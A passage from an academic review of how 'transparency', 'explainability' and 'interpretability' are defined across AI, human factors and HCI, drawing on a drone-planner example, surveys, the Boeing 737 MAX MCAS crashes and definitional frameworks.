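Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, consider the AI that governments use for tasks such as issuing parking fines and deciding on benefits. They find most work on AI explanation too technical for lay people, too focused on the model, and disconnected from any chance of changing the outcome. They adopt David Heald's distinction, from his work on government transparency, between *nominal* transparency, where an organisation releases information, and *effective* transparency, where the audience can understand and use it. Their term *meaningful transparency* requires that the information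 is technically possible to produce, connects to people's lives, and helps them act. A driver fined because a camera misread a number plate may care less about how the recognition model works than about seeing the photograph and finding out how to appeal.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave workers little opportunity to share information about the people who commissioned the work. Researchers built Turkopticon, which showed workers how these commissioners behaved and helped workers act together for better jobs. Murray-Rust and colleagues use this as an example, and by their definition it is a strong case of transparency, although it explains no algorithm. MYCIN's rule traces and Rudin's rule lists would not have given workers this information.

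Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI: 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. Participants rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, confidence indicators and independent audits, and reported whether an AI tool they used had each one.

| Group | Average importance (0–100) | Features reported as available | Current practice reflects their needs "very well" |
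|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 82 | 47% | 28% |
| Builders | 84 | 65% | 53% |
| Policymakers | 83 | 60% | 49% |

The groups cared about transparency almost equally but differed in how much they thought they had, probably in part because some knew better than others where to look. Of the end-users, 29 per cent knew of or had used system cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI system and its limitations, compared with 73 per cent of builders. A published card gives everyone the same information, but end-users are less likely to find it or be able to use it.

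People's priorities also changed with the task. Each end-user chose the three most useful features, first for a low-stakes question and then for a question about health. The share who chose information about the system's limits rose from 12 to 44 per cent. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single transparency standard can serve everyone.

Their survey supports that conclusion only in part. All three groups had similar ideas of what transparency is for, with privacy among the top two goals in each, and all wanted much better indicators of confidence. A common minimum standard might therefore help everyone, even if it left some needs unmet. The survey measured what people wanted and what they believed was available, but it didn't test whether builders understood the systems better than end-users did.

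### Certifying a system for a stated audience

If understandability varies with the audience, a certificate stating only that a system is "understandable" has no definite meaning. A buyer of the drone planner might conclude that nobody can certify understandability, and that a contract should specify only what the screen displays.

Intelligibility can be measured even though it is relative to the user. Toxicity is relative too. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, and toxicologists can measure the dose for each. Similarly, a tester can measure comprehension for a stated audience and task. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) takes this approach. It distinguishes AI novices, data experts and AI experts, and matches each group's goals to suitable evaluation methods.

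For the planner, a tester could recruit 40 trained operators and give each ten questions. Each question describes two plans and a change in the weather, and the operator has half a minute to predict which plan the planner will choose. Guessing would get about 200 of the 400 answers right. If the operators get 360 right, the tester can certify that trained operators can predict the planner's choices with 90 per cent accuracy under those conditions. If 40 untrained recruits get only 240 right, the certificate shouldn't cover untrained users.

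Such a certificate wouldn't apply to an investigator with different questions, or to the planner after its developers retrained it. A supplier could also raise the score by giving operators a longer course, without changing the planner. A buyer who only wants competent operators may not mind, but one who is choosing between two planners should give both groups of operators the same training, so that a difference in their scores reflects a difference between the planners.

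The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The drone planner has one main kind of user and one task, whereas people use chatbots for everything from recipes to medical questions. A tester could certify a chatbot for particular uses, but no practical set of tests would cover every use.

### What no audience can grasp

The relational view can also overstate the audience's role. Publishing a model such as COMPAS may be enough if secrecy is the only obstacle. But Sokol and Flach note that Rudin also recognises models too complex for *any* human to comprehend, and choosing a different audience will not make those intelligible.

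Sokol and Flach's example of a *decision tree* shows how size creates such a limit. A decision tree is a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, with a different branch for each answer. Each extra level of questions can double the number of endings. A tree with three levels has at most 2³ = 8 endings, which an operator could learn in a few minutes. A tree with 20 levels can have 2²⁰, or about a million. Someone who read one ending per second, day and night, would need 12 days to read them all and would remember very few.

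Even so, a patient reader can check a single recommendation from the larger tree by following the answers to 20 questions, though no one can understand the whole tree. The limit on what people can understand therefore depends on the task as well as the model, which fits the relational view.

Sokol and Flach propose having an algorithm do some of the reasoning. It could search the tree for a neighbouring ending with a different result and report the difference, such as "with one fewer windy crossing, the planner would have accepted this plan". Because the algorithm reads the tree directly, its answer can be exactly right. The operator then understands why the planner rejected this plan, but still can't grasp the whole tree.

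Structure and size both affect how intelligible a system is. The drone planner's network has no branches to follow, so a single score may depend on all two million of its weights. Neither experts nor novices can follow such a calculation, so an engineer can establish this without user testing.

A small model doesn't guarantee that people will understand it either. Sokol and Flach report that Bell and others found that people without technical expertise misread drawings of decision trees, assuming that the question at the top concerned the most important attribute. An engineer can therefore rule out some models from their size and structure, but has to test people to show that they can understand a model.

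## Two opposite meanings of transparency

The definitions so far differ over who should understand a system and how well, but they all concern what people can learn about it. In remote control, networking and parts of HCI, engineers use "transparent" in the opposite sense, to describe a system that its users don't notice.

Suppose the drone operator takes over one drone and flies it by hand, wearing a headset that shows the view from its camera. If the picture arrives without delay and the drone responds to the stick at once, the operator can look at the lake and steer without learning anything about how the link works. The link is then transparent in the *seeing-through* sense, meaning that the operator perceives and acts on a distant place as if there were no automation in between. Van de Merwe and colleagues illustrate this sense with remotely operated robots. Most human factors researchers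 use the *seeing-into* sense, in which an agent is transparent if the operator can see its actions, reasons and next steps.

Engineers can measure how close a remote-controlled arm comes to the seeing-through ideal. If a valve on the seabed resists the arm with 10 newtons, the operator's handle should push back with 10 newtons too. If friction in the machinery raises that to 14, the operator can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the valve, so the link is less transparent.

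Programmers use the word similarly. When a drone makes a transparent switch from one radio network to another, its video keeps playing and the operator isn't told about the change. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, quote an earlier observation that "transparency" in computer science is more likely to mean "a condition of information invisibility". If a contract required "transparent automation", one supplier could display every correction the automation made, another could hide them all, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

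### The invisible tool

The computer scientist Mark Weiser made the best-known statement of the seeing-through ideal in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), where he wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". He worked at PARC, the Xerox research centre, on *ubiquitous computing*, a plan to put hundreds of small connected computers in every room. One of his examples was the street sign, which people take in without being conscious of reading it. Another was the typical car, whose shop manual listed 22 electric motors and 25 solenoids. A very attentive driver might notice each motor starting, but Weiser saw no point in doing so.

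Two years later, Weiser's *The World is Not a Desktop* (1993) made this a rule for designers: "A good tool is an invisible tool." People who wear glasses look at the world, not at the glasses. Weiser added that invisibility depends on context and practice and is not a property of the tool itself. He could still type text-editing commands that he had consciously forgotten.

Weiser therefore objected to intelligent agents. Even two people need time and attention to work together smoothly, and he thought that a computer people had to talk to and command would demand too much of both. A few years earlier, Norman had wanted cockpit automation to give feedback more like the conversation of a good crew. Weiser was thinking of office workers who wanted to get on with other things, whereas Norman was thinking of pilots who had to take over when the automation reached its limit.

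Weiser linked his idea to phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. Martin Heidegger wrote in 1927 that a carpenter who is hammering well attends to the work rather than the hammer, and notices the hammer when it breaks. Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar point with an example that Weiser also used, in which a blind person using a cane feels the street rather than the cane.

Andrada and colleagues use *transparency-in-use* to mean that people can use a device without noticing it, and *reflective transparency* to mean that they can see how it works. They found that scholars mostly discuss the two in separate debates. They also quote the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who explains why neither implies the other. Users who understand exactly how a device works will still notice it if it is broken, and users may also use a device without noticing it while knowing nothing about how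 it works.

Andrada and colleagues give Facebook's EdgeRank, an algorithm that chose which posts people saw, as an example of a system with only the first property. Users could read their friends' news without noticing the algorithm, but could find out little about why it had picked those posts. Andrada and colleagues worry that such systems may bias people's actions in ways they can't detect. Some industrial decision-support systems are probably the reverse, with plenty of information about how they work but an awkward interface.

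### The case for "apparency"

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, repeat a 2019 proposal by two of them and other colleagues to call the seeing-into kind of transparency *apparency*, so that "transparency" doesn't have both meanings. They fear that designers trained in one discipline won't know how another uses the word. The designers could then misunderstand what a system is supposed to do, and inspectors would find it harder to check whether the system does it.

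They credit the word to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. The proposed name for seeing into a system therefore came from a field where engineers often want the opposite.

Robert Hoffman separately called for machine "apparency" at the 2019 National Academies panel. He was speaking of deep networks, and he objected to the metaphor itself: "If something cannot be seen, it cannot be understood." People don't see a perfectly clear window, so "transparent" seems a poor word for a machine they are supposed to examine. On this argument, the word would be misleading even if only one field used it.

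Both uses of "transparency" make sense as metaphors, but they differ in what is supposed to be clear. If a clock has a glass case, the case is transparent and the gears behind it are visible. Human factors researchers want a clear case around the automation, while Weiser wanted the whole clock to be clear so that people would see only the time. An engineer can't tell from the word alone which part should disappear.

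"Apparency" has not caught on. Skraaning and colleagues write "seeing-into transparency" through most of their report and return to "apparency" only when they classify designs. In the same year, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson's *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (2020) kept the word "transparency" and clarified it in brackets. Van de Merwe and colleagues call "apparent" the better term but keep "transparency". More recent titles also use the old word, such as *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025).

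Researchers have a practical reason to keep the word "transparency", because people use it to search for studies. For their review, van de Merwe and colleagues searched databases for keywords beginning with "transparen", "observab", "explainab" or "afford". They would have missed a study that used only "apparency".

### Glass, translucent and black boxes

Skraaning and colleagues also sort designs by how much of the automation an operator can see. They add a "translucent box" between the "glass box" and the "black box", terms engineers already used. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to the drone planner.

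| Box | What the operator can understand | Approaches they place there | Drone planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | The inner workings in depth | The SAT model, Coactive Design, Lyons's model and inherently interpretable models | The short sum, with each plan's penalties on the screen |
| Translucent | A simplified rationale that is useful but limited | No established framework | The neural network, with a line such as "plan B avoids strong wind" |
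| Black | Inputs and outputs only | Deep learning, and controls that engineers hide on purpose | The neural network, with only the letter B on the screen |

They suggest that designers of translucent systems could learn from how people work closely with partners they only partly understand, such as a rider with a horse or a hunter with a dog. They expect nuclear plants to need something like this if the industry adopts learning systems that nobody can fully explain.

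Skraaning and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black box. No one can follow a deep network in full, so its opacity is a limitation. Engineers can fully model a fly-by-wire system, which turns a pilot's movements of the controls into electronic commands, but they hide its workings because the pilot doesn't need to see them.

A system can also hide its workings and still be noticeable. A planner that prints only the letter B as its advice is transparent in neither sense, because it reveals nothing about its reasoning and the operator has to stop and decide whether to accept the advice.

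The glass box is similarly complicated, because the scheme is meant for end users but includes models that are interpretable by design, which may be glass boxes only to their developers.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how much harm the wrong choice between the two principles can do. Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger, more efficient engines further forward and higher on the wings, which made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s because training pilots on a new aircraft is expensive.

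Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor measured too high an angle between the wing and the oncoming air during manual flight, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It did this without notifying the pilots. As long as it worked, the plane could feel to them like an ordinary 737, much as a street looks ordinary to someone wearing glasses.

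On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. On 10 March 2019, false sensor data also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The total of 346 matches the figure in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*. Skraaning and colleagues give 364, apparently having swapped two digits.

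In their reading, Boeing deliberately moved from a seeing-into design to a seeing-through one. Early documents show that Boeing considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but it later merged this light with the failure indicator for the speed trim system. Emails called for removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. When the sensors failed, the crews had to fight a system they couldn't understand.

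Official investigations support much of this account. Indonesia's final report, quoted in The Phnom Penh Post, found that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". The investigators also criticised the design's reliance on a single sensor, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

It is less clear that a theory of interface design led Boeing to hide MCAS. Skraaning and colleagues quote a warning in the minutes of a Boeing meeting that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from customers, pilots and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft. Weiser's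 ideal doesn't require such secrecy, because a tool can be easy to ignore in use and still be fully described in its manual. He could count the motors in a car because the shop manual listed them.

Skraaning and colleagues also write that Boeing presumed MCAS would never need human intervention. This differs slightly from the finding of the NTSB, the American accident investigator, that the crews did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had expected. Boeing had therefore made assumptions about how pilots would respond if MCAS malfunctioned, but did not give them the information that would have helped them recognise the malfunction.

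The NTSB found that the pilots faced several alarms at once when MCAS malfunctioned. Aerospace America quotes the agency's conclusion that the combination did not prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately. The pilots could see the nose dropping and hear the alarms, but neither identified the cause, whereas a carpenter whose hammer breaks can see what has broken. Another light might have helped if it had named the cause, but it would have competed for their attention with everything else.

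The choice of interface can't explain the accidents by itself. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). One problem was a miscalibrated sensor that Lion Air's maintenance crews missed. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS after that crash. If so, leaving MCAS out of the manual explains less about the Ethiopian Airlines crash, which happened more than four months later.

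The investigations also show that the word "transparency" is ambiguous. According to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee blamed the crashes partly on "a lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management". The committee meant that Boeing had disclosed too little. Skraaning and colleagues made a different but compatible criticism. They blamed a design that followed the principle of seeing-through transparency, meaning that the software was too easy to overlook.

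### Electronic stability control

Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation doesn't need to be visible. Their example is electronic stability control in cars, which automatically compensates when the tyres lose grip during braking or steering. They describe it as working silently, credit it with saving thousands of lives worldwide each year, and see little technical reason to show drivers its inner workings.

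These figures show that stability control is valuable, but not how much of its value comes from being silent. Measuring that would require a comparison with an otherwise identical system that displayed what it was doing. The argument for silence is still plausible, because a skid can develop faster than a driver could read an explanation, and the driver has to keep steering and braking whether or not the system steps in.

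Skraaning and colleagues speculate that MCAS might have been safe as a silent system if it had required consistent readings from several sensors, if maintenance had been more reliable, and if the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots. They found no guidance to help designers choose between the two principles. The contrast between cars and the MAX suggests that the choice should depend partly on how much the design relies on a person to step in when the automation goes wrong. If that person has only seconds to act, they need to know about the automation already.

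### Silent in normal use, visible on failure

A system can be transparent in both senses at different times. Andrada and colleagues give the example of Google Maps. A driver needs directions that require little attention, but someone planning a trip may want to know why the program recommends a certain route and how to change it. Andrada and colleagues think a system probably can't be highly transparent in both senses at once.

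The warning light that Boeing considered would have followed the same pattern, coming on when something failed. Such a light depends on the automation detecting the failure, which can be difficult. Suppose a single sensor reports an angle of 25 degrees. With no other reading to compare, the software can't distinguish a steep angle from a broken sensor. If a second sensor reports 5 degrees, the software can detect that at least one is wrong, but not which. If a third reports 6 degrees, the software can reasonably ignore the reading of 25, carry on and report the fault.

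A warning that comes only after an outright failure can also come too late. The autopilot on Norman's 747 was working as intended when it compensated for the failing engine, so a failure light would have stayed off until the autopilot reached its limit. A designer could instead make the display respond to how hard the automation is working. For example, a drone could hold its course against the wind without alerting the operator until it was using 70 per cent of its power. If power use then rose by 5 percentage points a minute, the operator would have six minutes to act before the drone reached its limit. Such a display could still miss the unexpected kinds of trouble that concerned Norman.

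The operator also has to know what the warning means. A light labelled "MCAS" would have meant little to a pilot who had never heard of MCAS. Operators can't build a mental model of a silent system by watching it work, so they depend more on the manual and training than they would with a visible one.

A system can be transparent in both senses at once to different people. A drone operator can watch a lake over a video link without noticing the link itself, while an engineer at another screen monitors the link's delays and signal strength.

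Both meanings can apply at once, when a user sees through one part of a system into another. An experienced operator reads the icons on the planner's map without thinking about them, and so learns why the planner prefers plan B. Andrada and colleagues use the term *representational transparency* for how easily a user can interpret a device's symbols, and class it as a form of transparency-in-use. A display that shows the planner's reasoning works best when its symbols are easy to interpret, because an operator who has to puzzle over them has less of the half-minute left to think about the plan.

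## The case that the words are synonyms

The seeing-through sense of "transparency" clearly differs from the seeing-into sense, and Kalman's "observability" doesn't involve people. Otherwise, the words mostly concern how well people can know what a system is doing and why, and many researchers use them as synonyms. On this view, a human factors researcher who calls the drone planner transparent and an AI researcher who calls it explainable are using different words for the same property because they trained in different fields, just as a British cook says "aubergine" and an American says "eggplant".

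The introduction to the 2019 National Academies panel partly supports this view. It treats "observability" and "apparency" as other names for transparency. It describes explainable software as the AI community's concern, but gives both communities the same goal of appropriate trust. *Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) uses interpretability and transparency as "functionally equivalent" terms.

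### Definitions that lead back to understanding

The main argument for the synonym view is that definitions of the different words all involve a person understanding something. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) equate explainability with interpretability and define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". They adapted that phrase from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who used it to define interpretability.

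*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, also ties explainability closely to human understanding and denies that it is a technical concept. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes interpretability, explainability and transparency as a family that shares the goal of making models comprehensible to people, but then defines each one separately.

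Nauta and colleagues' notation shows how one word can cover different designs. A model *f* turns an input *x* into an output *f(x)*, and a method *e* produces the explanation *e(f(x))*. For the drone planner's network, *e* is the separate program that prints "plan B avoids strong wind". The planner's short sum is its own explanation, so *e* = *f*. A supporter of the synonym view can say that these are two ways for engineers to give the operator the same thing.

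Authors also define the words differently. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, found that some scholars define explainability by the particular features that influence an output, while others include everything that makes an AI system more understandable. For the drone planner, the narrow definition would cover a list such as "wind, flight time", while the broad one might also cover a training course. That difference is as large as many of those drawn between explainability and transparency, so an author's choice of word may reveal little about which property the author means.

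But a common goal doesn't make two properties the same. Brakes and seat belts both protect passengers, and a car can have either without the other. Researchers who use these words often measure something other than human understanding. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88 per cent of a small sample. Of the papers, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, on which an explanation can score perfectly even if nobody understands it, but only 11 per cent included a user study.

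### Reviewers who search for every word

People who review research have a practical reason to treat the words as equivalent. Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences, and 312 of those papers introduced a method of explaining AI. They treated the terms as synonyms so that they would not exclude work because of its terminology. A review limited to papers on "explainability" could miss a test of the same method in a paper on "interpretability".

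Van de Merwe and colleagues took a similar approach in human factors. Their search string joined the four word stems mentioned earlier, from "Transparen\*" to "Afford\*", with OR, so a paper needed only one of them, along with a word for automation and one for its effects on operators. The search returned 1,714 results, or 1,575 without duplicates, of which they read 59 in full and kept 17. They also say that a lack of transparency, observability, explainability or affordance causes the same problem, which is that operators may struggle to understand what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next.

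However, joining search words with OR makes a database return papers that contain any of them, whether or not the words mean the same thing. The search term "afford\*", for example, also matches "affordable". Moshkovitz and colleagues searched for "interpretability" to avoid missing papers, but they still distinguish interpretable models from post hoc explanations of opaque ones. When Abdul and colleagues searched for "transparency" and similar words, they had to remove papers on location transparency (access to resources on a network) and social transparency (people's awareness of each other). Reviewers have good reason to search for every word so that they don't miss papers, but they can still separate the meanings when they report what they found.

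Nauta and colleagues equate the two words, then divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including correctness and compactness. They warn that a convincing explanation may be incorrect. Their survey shows that researchers can treat the field's main words as synonyms without losing the distinctions that matter, provided they have other words for those distinctions.

### Distinctions that later authors dropped

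Supporters of the synonym view can also point out that fine distinctions between the words have not lasted. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, distinguished interpretable systems, whose mechanisms users can study, from comprehensible ones, which may be opaque but output symbols that help users make sense of a result. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, judged this distinction unnecessary in practice. They also decided that one definition of intelligibility, how well a person can predict the effect of a change in the system, was just one way to measure interpretability, and they included intelligibility, comprehensibility and understandability under interpretability.

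But Markus and colleagues keep some terms distinct. They argue that explainability requires both interpretability, meaning that people can understand the explanation, and fidelity, their word for faithfulness. By that definition, the drone planner would not be explainable if its short, clear explanation about wind were unfaithful.

They dropped the 2017 distinction because they thought fidelity already captured the problem. They reason that a lack of access to a model's inner workings limits how accurately an explanation can describe the model. They therefore kept much of the distinction under the name "fidelity".

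Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability, while others use the words interchangeably or treat the difference as secondary. Zhong adds that the distinctions often rest on the intuitions of particular disciplines rather than shared principles. This fits the view that the words are synonyms, but researchers could also disagree in this way if there were several real properties and they had not agreed which word should name which.

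### How researchers use the words

Studies of usage can show researchers' habits and which communities ignore each other's work, but they can't establish whether two words name the same property. Shoppers use "weight" and "mass" interchangeably, but a bag of flour on the Moon would keep its mass and lose most of its weight. Two communities that never cite each other might also be studying the same thing under different names.

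Doran and colleagues searched for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh" in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 on language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science. They adjusted the counts to make conferences and years comparable. All three groups of words showed a similar pattern, and "explain" was much more common in cognitive science than elsewhere.

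We would expect similar patterns if the words were synonyms, but also if authors who discuss one property tend to discuss the others. The search was also crude, because "compreh" matches "comprehensive", which authors often use to describe their own experiments.

Doran and colleagues then looked at which words were unusually common within 20 words of these terms. In cognitive science these included "participant" and "task", whereas researchers in the other fields wrote about a "model". Language researchers often mentioned features and examples, and neural network researchers mentioned methods and algorithms. Researchers in different fields therefore seem to have different concerns when they discuss explanation. Because Doran and colleagues pooled the three groups of words, their comparison can't show whether authors within one field use "interpret" and "comprehend" differently.

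Abdul and colleagues studied citations instead. They started with 104 papers they knew to be relevant and 261 from a database search, then cut the total to 289 core papers. They collected 12,412 later papers that cited the core ones and mapped the core papers, placing two closer together when the same later papers cited both. The map showed 28 clusters, which they grouped into nine communities.

Research on recommender systems, intelligent agents and context-aware systems was closely connected. Research on algorithmic fairness and on interpretable classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) had mostly developed independently. The newer work on interpretable machine learning also had few links to earlier research on explaining expert systems such as MYCIN. On a standard measure of how sharply a network divides into communities, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the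 maximum, the map's score was 0.707. The map's design probably raised this score, because a later paper that cites only one core paper can't connect two communities.

Isolation like this would explain how several words for one property could stay in use. But Abdul and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap between the newer and older work: the newer researchers may use different techniques, address very different problems, or have neglected the older work. Neglect fits the synonym view, as do different techniques for the same purpose. If the problems are different, though, researchers may have good reason to use different words. Abdul and colleagues also found that researchers in algorithmic fairness and interaction design use quite different vocabularies, but the fairness researchers study effects on society, while the designers study how people learn to use new interfaces.

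For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in explaining language-processing systems, most of them in industry and the rest at research institutions. When asked about the terms, seven said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. But ten said that explainability concerns a model's output, regardless of its inner workings, and ten said that interpretability concerns understanding the model itself.

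The two groups, of seven and ten, add up to 17, so at least two of the 15 interviewees must have called the words interchangeable and also given explainability a meaning of its own. They may have meant that colleagues rarely misunderstand each other when they swap the words. The interviewers also asked them to define and differentiate the terms, which may have encouraged some to draw a distinction they seldom use. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

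### The costs of treating the words as synonyms

Authors who treat the words as interchangeable can easily misreport work that depends on the difference. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) credited a definition of explainability to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had been defining interpretability. In a single sentence, they also reported Lipton's warning that inconsistent terms can cause misunderstandings and described him as dividing explainability into transparency and interpretability. Lipton had made interpretability the broad term, with transparency and post hoc explanations under it. They corrected both mistakes, which they call oversights, in two footnotes added to a version of the chapter posted in 2026.

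The mistake about Doshi-Velez and Kim does little harm, because their definition is broad enough to suit either word, but the mistake about Lipton matters more. One of the chapter's examples is a system that predicts which students will fail a physics exam. If that system were a formula short enough to work through by hand, it would be interpretable in Lipton's sense without any further explanation. The chapter uses "interpretability" mainly for post hoc explanations, so in its terms the formula would be transparent but might not be interpretable. A school that required an "interpretable" system could therefore accept the formula under Lipton's usage but reject it under the chapter's.

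When two properties share a name, people can cite evidence about one as if it applied to the other. Suppose a trial found that doctors caught more errors when they used an inspectable model. A company might cite the trial as evidence for "explainable AI" and then sell an opaque model with post hoc explanations, which the trial had not tested. Rudin uses one name for the whole field, "interpretability/explainability/comprehensibility/transparency", but still distinguishes between properties within it, objecting to recent work that explains black boxes instead of building interpretable models.

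Afroogh and colleagues go further and claim that the ambiguity lets some defenders of explainable AI remain "strategically flexible" when critics challenge them. For example, if a critic shows that post hoc explanations are often unfaithful, a defender could reply that explainable AI also includes models that people can read. This reply is true under the broad definition, but it doesn't answer the criticism.

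People who treat the words as synonyms can avoid these problems by naming the property they mean another way, as Nauta and colleagues do. But readers may not notice the change in terminology, especially those who know the work only from a summary.

### Whether the words are worth defining

The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute over how to deal with the confusion over terms. Some researchers think that attempts to define the terms are futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary. Others propose explicit definitions to tell the terms apart. Longo and colleagues want definitions because they believe that inconsistent language hinders applied research and work between disciplines.

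They cite Lipton and two other works as examples of opposition to definitions, but at least two of the three are less opposed than this suggests. Doran and colleagues read Lipton as calling on researchers to formulate their problems and definitions, and wrote their own paper in response. Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, argue that a single definition is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage of the field, which leaves room for one later. They draw on a theory that social groups shape technology and that different groups interpret the same technology differently. They fear that imposing one interpretation too early could stifle innovation and lead to premature conclusions.

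Moshkovitz and colleagues expect that developing more methods without clear goals will probably add to the confusion in explainable AI rather than lead to agreement. They point out that practice came before theory in deep learning too, but researchers there could tell that they were making progress because their models' predictions improved. Moshkovitz and colleagues see no such clear signal in explainable AI. Only 11 per cent of the papers they analysed formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

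They want definitions that depend on an explanation's purpose, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. This is compatible with Ehsan and Riedl's objection to a single definition, because a developer and a drone operator could each have a precise but different definition.

At a minimum, Longo and colleagues demand that authors always define their terms. Someone who opposes a universal definition could accept this, although readers would still have to learn a new vocabulary with each paper. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted common definitions, which Dhaini and colleagues think would especially help newcomers.

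Longo and colleagues would prefer to settle the definitions "once and for all". They suggest identifying how people already use the words, comparing the proposed definitions, and judging them against agreed criteria. They warn against inventing completely new meanings, which would probably make the confusion worse.

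## Frameworks and standards that give each word its own meaning

Longo and colleagues want researchers to agree on definitions, and several groups have tried to provide them by giving each word its own meaning. Standards bodies and legislators have also written definitions, which matter to companies because a supplier may one day have to prove that a product meets them. Nearly all of these proposals distinguish between the words, but they often define the same word differently.

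### Disclosing and clarifying

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) make one of the clearest proposals in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*. They collected published definitions of transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability, and found that each word had been defined at least once as how well people can understand an AI system. They use two of the words for what a system does and the other two for what its user gains.

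*Transparency* means that a system discloses information about itself, which may concern its goals, beliefs and decisions, or facts about its development, such as its intended users. *Explainability* means that the system clarifies this information by showing how one thing causes or relates to another. Verhagen and colleagues call both properties active, because the system supplies the information or clarification, and objective, because engineers can build them without knowing any particular user's state of mind.

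*Interpretability* is how far users can draw their own meanings and explanations from what the system discloses. *Understandability* is how much they know of the disclosed facts and the relationships between them. Verhagen and colleagues call both passive and subjective, because they reflect what a user knows and depend on the user's background.

In their example, a robot and a person search a collapsed house for victims. If the robot doesn't disclose its decisions, it is *incomprehensible*. If it discloses its decision that they should search the kitchen, it becomes *interpretable*, because the person can guess that it has detected something urgent there. If it also clarifies the decision by saying that its sensors show two people trapped in the kitchen, it becomes *understandable*.

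An interpretable system demands more mental effort because the user has to infer the reasons, and may infer the wrong ones. Suppose the robot says only that it will save all the children first. Its partner might conclude that the house contains many children and few adults. If the robot adds that children are the most vulnerable, its partner doesn't have to guess the reason.

Verhagen and colleagues also connect the words to what people can do with a system. A person who knows that the robot intends to search the kitchen can already overrule it or tell it to go in first and check that the room is safe. They think people need understandability to contest a decision, predict the next one, check that the reasoning makes sense and trace a decision to its cause. The claim about prediction is doubtful, since long experience with a system may be enough to predict its decisions. They present these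 links as claims to test, and suggest freezing a simulation at random moments to ask users, for example, which room the robot will search next.

Designers can use the distinction to decide when a system should explain itself. For example, a rescue drone could just disclose its decisions while its operator is busy, and clarify them when the operator has more time or a poor mental model of the drone. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) keeps the distinction and describes a firefighting robot system that proposes its next destination and explains the choice.

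The framework barely addresses false explanations. If the drone planner adds "because plan B avoids strong wind", the explanation appears to clarify the recommendation whether or not wind affected the scores. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only cases where the user's understanding matches the system. A buyer who adopted their definitions would therefore need a separate requirement that explanations be faithful to the system.

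### Systems that are comprehensible but opaque

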